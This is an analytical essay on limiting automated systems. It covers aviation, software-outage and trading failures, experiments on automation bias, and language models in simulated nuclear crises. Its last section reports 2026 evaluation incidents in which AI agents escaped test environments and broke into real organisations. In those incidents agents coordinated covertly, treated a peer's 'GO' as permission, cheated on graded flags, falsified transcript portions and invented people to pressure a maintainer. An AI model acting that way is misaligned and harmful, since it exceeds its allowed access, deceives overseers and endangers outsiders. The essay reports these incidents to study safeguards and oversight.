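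Every 737 MAX in service had the same design, and airlines kept flying them for over four months after the first crash, until the worldwide grounding in March 2019 ended the danger. *Indonesia releases final report on Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crash* (World of Aviation, 2019) reports that Boeing's remedy was to tighten the limits on MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would respond to a false reading no more than once, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column.

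### One fault in millions of computers

The American company CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of a computer's operating system, where it can watch for attacks on everything else. If software crashes there, the whole computer crashes. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows customers a small file describing new patterns of attack.

CrowdStrike explained the fault in an analysis published the following month. The file's format had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier files allowed any value in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm. The new file required the program to check that field, so the program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. A tool CrowdStrike used to check such files had wrongly approved this one.

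CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, it had crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and made hospitals postpone treatment. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not received it, but many of the others could not restart normally. Technicians had to repair many of these by hand, and nearly all the affected computers were working again after about ten days.

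CrowdStrike did not limit how many computers could receive these files at once. It released new versions of its main program in stages, and cautious customers could stay a version behind, but neither precaution applied to these files. If the company had first sent the faulty file to one computer in a hundred, it would probably have discovered the fault after crashing about 85,000 machines. It has since introduced staged releases for these files as well. A drawback of staged releases is that different computers run different versions for a time. Knight had also installed its new code in stages, and its disaster began on the one server that had not received it.

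### Automation that takes over from people

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they faint in a tight turn or lose track of how close the ground is. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Just before recovery becomes impossible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

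Requiring the pilot's approval would have made the system useless to anyone who had fainted, so pilots would have died under a rule that a person must always make the final decision. But like a reactor's automatic shutdown, the system is tightly contained. It acts for only a few seconds, and the pilot can override it. Its designers also put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions.

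MCAS also moved an aircraft's nose without the pilot's command, so the amount of autonomy doesn't explain why one system saved people and the other killed them. The more important differences were how good the evidence had to be before the system acted, how often it could act and how easily the pilot could counter it.

### Where the limits failed

| Case | Main limit that was missing or too weak | Harm | What stopped it |
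|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | None, since the program could only warn | None | Petrov's judgement, with other officers above him |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Connections between trading programs | Over 20,000 cancelled trades | A five-second halt, then the return of buyers |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Authority to send orders | Over $460 million lost | Knight stopped the orders after 45 minutes |
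| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Authority to move the tail surface | 346 deaths | Worldwide grounding |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Number of copies that changed at once | 8.5 million crashed computers | Withdrawal after 78 minutes, then repairs |

All five programs had narrow tasks, so a ban on general-purpose AI would not have prevented any of these failures. The remedies that worked limited the other three dimensions, and several worked before anyone had found the fault. For example, the Chicago exchange paused trading without knowing who was selling.

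The evidence on human oversight is mixed. Petrov and the off-duty Lion Air pilot both understood the machine well enough to distrust it, and had some way to act on that judgement. Knight's technicians had the authority to intervene but misunderstood the problem, and the pilots on the two fatal flights had little time and faced confusing alarms.

### What accident records leave out

These cases are famous because something went wrong, or nearly did. Nobody holds an inquiry when a limit works, or when a program runs for 20 years without a limit and never needs one. Even a large collection of accidents can mislead. Suppose that nine in ten trading disasters happen at firms without a cap on orders. If nine in ten of all trading firms have no cap, the cap may make no difference. Finding out would require counting the firms that had no disaster as well.

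Aviation is an exception, since airlines record every flight and investigators examine almost every crash. But even a good estimate of risk helps only if the people who receive it are willing to act on it. After the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that uncorrected 737 MAXs could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

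Investigators can also disagree about causes or decline to rank them. World of Aviation lists nine contributing factors from Indonesia's Lion Air report in chronological order. They range from design assumptions to a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Removing any one of them might have prevented the crash, so singling out the missing limit on MCAS is a matter of judgment. The account of the Flash Crash changed five years later, when US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day, which the regulators' report had not mentioned.

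None of the five programs had learned its behaviour from data. Official findings about learned systems in fatal accidents are still scarce. In the best-known case, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. US investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. But they gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. Someone who counted only probable causes would therefore classify the crash as human error, even though the software had failed first and the driver was the safeguard.

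The scale of these accidents also limits what they can prove. The deadliest killed 346 of the world's more than 8 billion people. In each case, people outside the failed system could help. Technicians had working computers they could use to repair the broken ones, and regulators could ground one type of aircraft while others kept flying. These cases therefore support premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 up to the scale of a market or an industry. Accident records cannot settle premise 4. On that premise, these cases mainly show how much recovery depends on the parts of society that a failure leaves intact.

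### Learning from disasters that did not happen

Near misses are often the only record for events that have never happened. Computers have helped to watch for missile attacks for about 65 years, and no false alarm has led to a nuclear war. After a period without failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the length of the period, which here is 3/65, or nearly 5% a year. So the absence of a war by itself rules out only very high risks.

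Near misses let analysts split the risk into two parts:

yearly risk of accidental war = false alarms per year × chance that a false alarm leads to war.

The record gives some idea of how often serious false alarms happen, but little idea of how likely each one is to lead to war. Suppose there have been five, none of which led to war. If each had the same chance p of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war all five times is (1 − p)^5, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.45. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record cannot rule out that nearly half of all serious false alarms would lead to war. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300 serious false alarms without a war.

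Nobody thinks the true chance is close to a half, because analysts also know how many officers had to agree, which sensors could contradict one another and what Soviet forces planned to do after a warning. This knowledge is far more informative than the five cases, but it depends on secret arrangements that may have changed. The alarms also differed in how easy they were to doubt. A warning of 2,200 missiles would have been harder to dismiss than the warning of five if the other sensors had been out of action.

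Any record of survival is also biased, because nobody would be left to list a false alarm that had ended civilisation. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argue that it can make people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have wiped them out. Researchers dispute how much it should change an estimate, and the effect would be much weaker for a nuclear war that left many survivors.

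Near misses are more informative about particular safeguards. In 1983, the satellite system reported five launches when there had been none. An automatic response connected directly to that system would have acted on the false report, and we can conclude this without estimating how likely war was. But we can't tell from this incident how often a person in Petrov's position would have believed the computer.

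## Experiments on human control and on models given command

Petrov's decision is a single case, but experimenters can show the same faulty advice to many people and count how many follow it. Premise 5 needs this kind of evidence because encapsulation relies on a person to catch the errors that fixed limits don't stop.

### Following wrong advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simple flight simulator with gauges to monitor. Half also had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted,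 these students followed it about 65% of the time.

Professionals make the same mistake as students, who may be careless because they have nothing at stake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

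Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Average accuracy was 85% with the unaltered advice and 73% with the altered advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by more than 20 points. Some of that drop comes from losing good advice rather than from being misled, because the comparison group had good advice and the trial had no group without AI.

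Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors but abandoned 23 correct answers.

In 48 of the decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the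 result casts doubt on the hope that documentation will make oversight work, because these physicians did examine the evidence, but the AI they were reviewing had chosen it.

A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists did worse after seeing the AI's answer in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of these they had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. The AI was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its wrong answers led a pathologist to do worse. That is better than in the dermatology study, but the overall rate of harm was low mainly because the AI rarely made mistakes.

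Showing reviewers the machine's reasoning may not fully protect them from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that revealing a model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers, though the study was too imprecise to measure the size of that effect.

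None of these rates applies directly to a hospital ward. Participants in an experiment know that no patient will die, which may make them careless. They also see far more errors than most users of a working product would. A pharmacist who sees one dangerous order in ten thousand has much less reason to stay alert than a radiologist who sees 12 in 40. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites some evidence from ordinary practice, a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases.

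### When a reviewer makes things worse

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's errors but also overrule it when it is right, so catching errors is not enough to make them useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

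The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same interface for several tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

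The dosing program shows how an equally careful reviewer can be useful one year and harmful the next. Suppose that the program gets 2% of orders wrong, and that the pharmacist catches 65% of the wrong ones but also spoils 1% of the right ones. Per hundred orders she removes 1.3 errors and adds 0.98, so the error rate falls from 2% to about 1.7%. If engineers then improve the program until it gets only 0.5% wrong, she removes 0.325 errors and adds 0.995, and the rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.2%. With an error rate e, a catch rate c and a rate of spoiled orders f, review reduces the number of errors only if

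e × c > (1 − e) × f.

As programs improve, e shrinks and this condition becomes harder to meet, which is a serious problem for advocates of encapsulation who claim that adding a person always improves decisions. A more defensible claim is that a person makes the errors less severe. If the pharmacist's own mistakes are slightly low doses and the ones she catches include tenfold overdoses, she may save lives even if the total number of errors rises. The pooled experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, so they don't settle whether people are good at stopping rare disasters.

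In over 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think results might improve if the work were divided in advance, with the person and the AI each doing only the parts they do better. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their combined result was inconclusive. For the dosing program, dividing the work could mean asking the pharmacist only about unusual orders, where her knowledge of the patient matters most.

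Newer trials have not overturned the main finding. *AI Consilium* describes three, none of which showed that a physician with AI reliably beats AI alone. In the first of two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well alone. In the second, it improved their treatment decisions, but they took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician did.

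### Loss of skill

A reviewer can also get worse through lack of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel but still did some examinations without it. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

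The study was observational, so doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and other things changed over the same months. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, which supports this second explanation. Lost skill alone would not easily explain the drop, unless the AI failed to make up for what the doctors had lost. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention once they were used to a machine that prompted them.

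Either explanation matters for encapsulation, since containment often depends on people being able to take over when someone switches the program off. A hospital that has used automatic dosing for ten years may have few pharmacists who can still calculate difficult doses quickly. Regular practice without the program would help, although it would take time and perhaps reduce accuracy. The colonoscopy study justifies measuring the effect, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is or how long it lasts.

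### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models do when they make military decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models of the time each run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

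Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

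In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. Each model played itself once, and its rates count both sides of that game.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
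| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. No model made even a small concession, though eight of the options allowed one.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

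The rules explain some of the violence. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player could win by choosing it if the other side did not. Some of the instructions also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate rates precisely, as Payne acknowledges, and no people played the same games for comparison.

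A much larger study had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many versions of 151 written scenarios, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they chose to threaten or use them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

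The contrast between 95% and 2% is partly a matter of counting. Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 choices per game. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the proportion of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47.

So a model that looks restrained in one answer could still start a nuclear war in nearly half of such games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the rules, storylines and models.

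The most useful result for the tool argument is that the models' answers were unstable. All five repetitions agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, although real differences in military doctrine could justify part of that gap. Answers can also depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixed nine rounds of a crisis in advance and varied only the language in which a model decided the tenth. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

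Consistency would not make a model safe either. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in escalation scenarios, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that war games are a way to study human judgement, and that games between models show only how models behave. This is a good objection to using such games to predict what governments will do, but it matters less here, because the question is what a model would do with authority. They also offer a plausible explanation for the escalation, which is that models learn from a distorted sample, since published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, while officials discuss their doubts in private.

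Even so, a game is weak evidence about real command. A model may treat the crisis as fiction. Officers can check sensors, call superiors or wait, while Jensen and colleagues gave their models a short list of actions that didn't include consulting allies or asking for more information. A military system would also have its own instructions, data and safeguards, which could make it behave better or worse. The experiments justify refusing these models authority over weapons until someone shows they are reliable, but the results don't provide a probability of war.

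Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a nuclear crisis, a model is therefore more likely to advise than to make the decision. It might summarise intelligence or list options for an officer who has a few minutes to decide. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that people skip independent checks most often when they are under heavy mental load. The officer would be under such a load, so keeping a person in charge would not remove the model's influence.

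### When oversight is only on paper

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, for reasons like those the experiments show. As a result, the requirement can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable even though the reviewer doesn't prevent the harm, so an agency can adopt the algorithm and then avoid responsibility for the results. He would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm, and to submit their case to public review.

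Green's second point is stronger. The first goes too far if it means reviewers achieve nothing, since the dermatologists resisted most of the wrong advice. But a hospital that has never measured how many errors its pharmacists catch might well buy a worse dosing program because a pharmacist will check it. The rule would then make patients less safe, even if the pharmacist catches some of the errors.

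Defenders of oversight reply that it works when the reviewer has time to decide, independent information and real authority to refuse. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

Time helps if people use it to think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people pause or commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. Participants disliked the most effective designs, which suggests that staff would try to get around them. The participants answered questions about food online, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

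Independent information is necessary but not sufficient. The students in the flight simulator had perfect gauges and often ignored them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The information therefore has to be both separate from the system and easy to check. A second laboratory's kidney result would meet both conditions if the screen showed it next to the first.

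The best evidence on human authority to overrule an algorithm comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each report a risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied how staff responded when a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. This shows that ordinary staff can catch a machine's errors in real work. However, the study covers only one office, and it can't show how much of the staff's success came from their authority to disagree, because they had also spoken to callers and could look up other records.

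Managers can test whether their own reviewers do the same. Airport security agencies insert fake weapons into X-ray images and record how often screeners notice them. A hospital could likewise plant false orders, provided that a separate block kept them from reaching patients. This would measure how often pharmacists catch errors, which would answer Green's demand for evidence, and give them a reason to stay alert.

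The earlier estimate that three independent safeguards would let through one dangerous order in a million assumed that the pharmacist, like the other two, missed only 1%. If she misses 35%, as the dermatologists did when they had started out right, the figure becomes

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.000035,

or 35 in a million. She still stops about two-thirds of the orders that reach her, so she is a working part of the containment. But if a shared fault defeats the other two safeguards, more than a third of the dangerous orders will reach patients. Without time, a separate source of information or permission to refuse, her part in the containment is closer to nominal, and the fixed limits have to be strong enough to work without her.

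## What AI agents did in 2026 when limits failed

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly reached computers that their developers had never meant them to access, and no person mediated their actions in the way Jaeger expects. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Developers switch off the filters that normally block such requests because they want to know what the model could do for a determined attacker. The agent may then work for hours without anyone approving its steps, so safety depends heavily on how well the test environment contains it.

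### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could download software from an internal store that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used the store to exchange messages, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face.

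Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part.

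According to OpenAI's technical account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also collected credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Some agents later took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

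None of this improved the agents' scores. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents there had already got the right flag by cheating, but they reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI thinks the agents went to Hugging Face for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked. Either way, the agents did serious damage in pursuit of a test score. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

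Permission also failed as a limit. One agent noted in its reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but hundreds carried on.

People had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day. The attack on Hugging Face had died down by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. OpenAI's next alarm came on 19 July, three days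 after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Knight Capital's staff had similarly overlooked 97 e-mails.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI for their investigation and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but anyone who relies on monitoring needs to be sure that agents can't edit what the monitor reads.

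### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

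In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before the registry's own security removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. The third model, an internal research version, broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

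Meta disclosed a similar case in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. An unnamed source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had also changed that company's internal systems. Whether Irregular made one mistake or several, two competing developers were exposed through the same supplier, which is how common-cause failures often begin.

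In July, Anthropic thought its models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation after further work. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

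The same assessment adds a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

### A rate from 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation with seven models. In 10 of these runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

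In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the volunteer or employee who had to approve the code, but that person refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the activity, which had begun three days earlier, and found no real-world harm. It judged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because only human vigilance had prevented it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day.

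If each run used only one model, AISI's figures break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate therefore depends mostly on how often AISI happened to run Mythos 5. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but this is only weak reassurance because their true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The runs were also not all independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the ten cases may amount to only a few separate events. This makes the usual confidence interval for 10 cases in 122 runs, roughly 4% to 15%, too narrow.

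The 8% figure comes from a test with safeguards removed and shouldn't be applied to ordinary use. AISI asked the agents to carry out a cyberattack, gave them open internet access, switched off the developers' filters and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Almost none of these conditions apply when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

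Restoring the safeguards appears to make a large difference. In later experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If AISI's rate fell by a factor of 100, to about 1 in 1,200, a million runs would still include about 800 with unsanctioned actions. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI used different models and a different test, but a low rate per run may not be enough when the number of copies is unlimited.

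Anthropic's first review suggests a far lower rate than AISI's, with break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Many of Anthropic's runs were also presumably in properly sealed environments. A fair comparison would need the number of runs in which the agent had a way out.

### Pauses and repairs

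OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later, they found and shut down another version from the same family. Even a developer with full authority over its models can have trouble switching them off if it doesn't know everywhere they are running.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August. By 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI also kept much of the work on its next model, Astra, paused until it met stricter security rules, because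 Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Carlucci and colleagues gave their imaginary company the same 30-minute delay and treated it as a hazard. OpenAI wants to eventually automate shutdown in severe cases.

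OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such estimates are easier to make after the event, when engineers know what to look for. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call had let the test continue.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and to confirm that the task can be solved. A new filter ends a run if the model tries to escape. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its evaluations and most of its training, though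 some high-risk environments remained paused.

Extra safeguards can fail together when they rely on the same wrong information. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation. The same problem arises when several safeguards all use the same wrong kidney figure.

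### Missing limits or limits that failed?

An advocate of encapsulation can argue that most of these agents had never been encapsulated. In Anthropic's four cases and in Meta's, someone had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had opened its connection deliberately. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In a letter after the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Even OpenAI's agents shared a store connected to the internet, and many used the same credential to enter it. OpenAI has since removed the store from that environment.

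The Hugging Face attack also supports the reading that encapsulation works only while the system inside is weak or narrow. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the agents got out by exploiting flaws that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer knew about. After engineers blocked one route, agents needed only about a day to find another. A weaker model might have stayed inside the same environment and left everyone thinking it was secure. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

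The two explanations overlap, because a capable agent makes ordinary mistakes more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 test environment in 100 has a gap. A weak agent that finds 1 gap in 50 escapes from 1 environment in 5,000. A stronger agent that finds half of the gaps escapes from 1 in 200, even though the engineers are no more careless. A standard of configuration that was once adequate can therefore become inadequate as agents improve.

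Neither reading is a strong argument against keeping narrow programs contained. The dosing program can only calculate doses, so if the limit on its connections failed, it would not try to use the internet, even over years, and the hospital would still be protected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had broad abilities, an assignment to break into something and a lot of time. Their conduct is a strong reason not to put such an agent in a power station with only a network barrier to contain it.

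A hospital that uses only narrow programs is still exposed to other people's agents. Agents run by others broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

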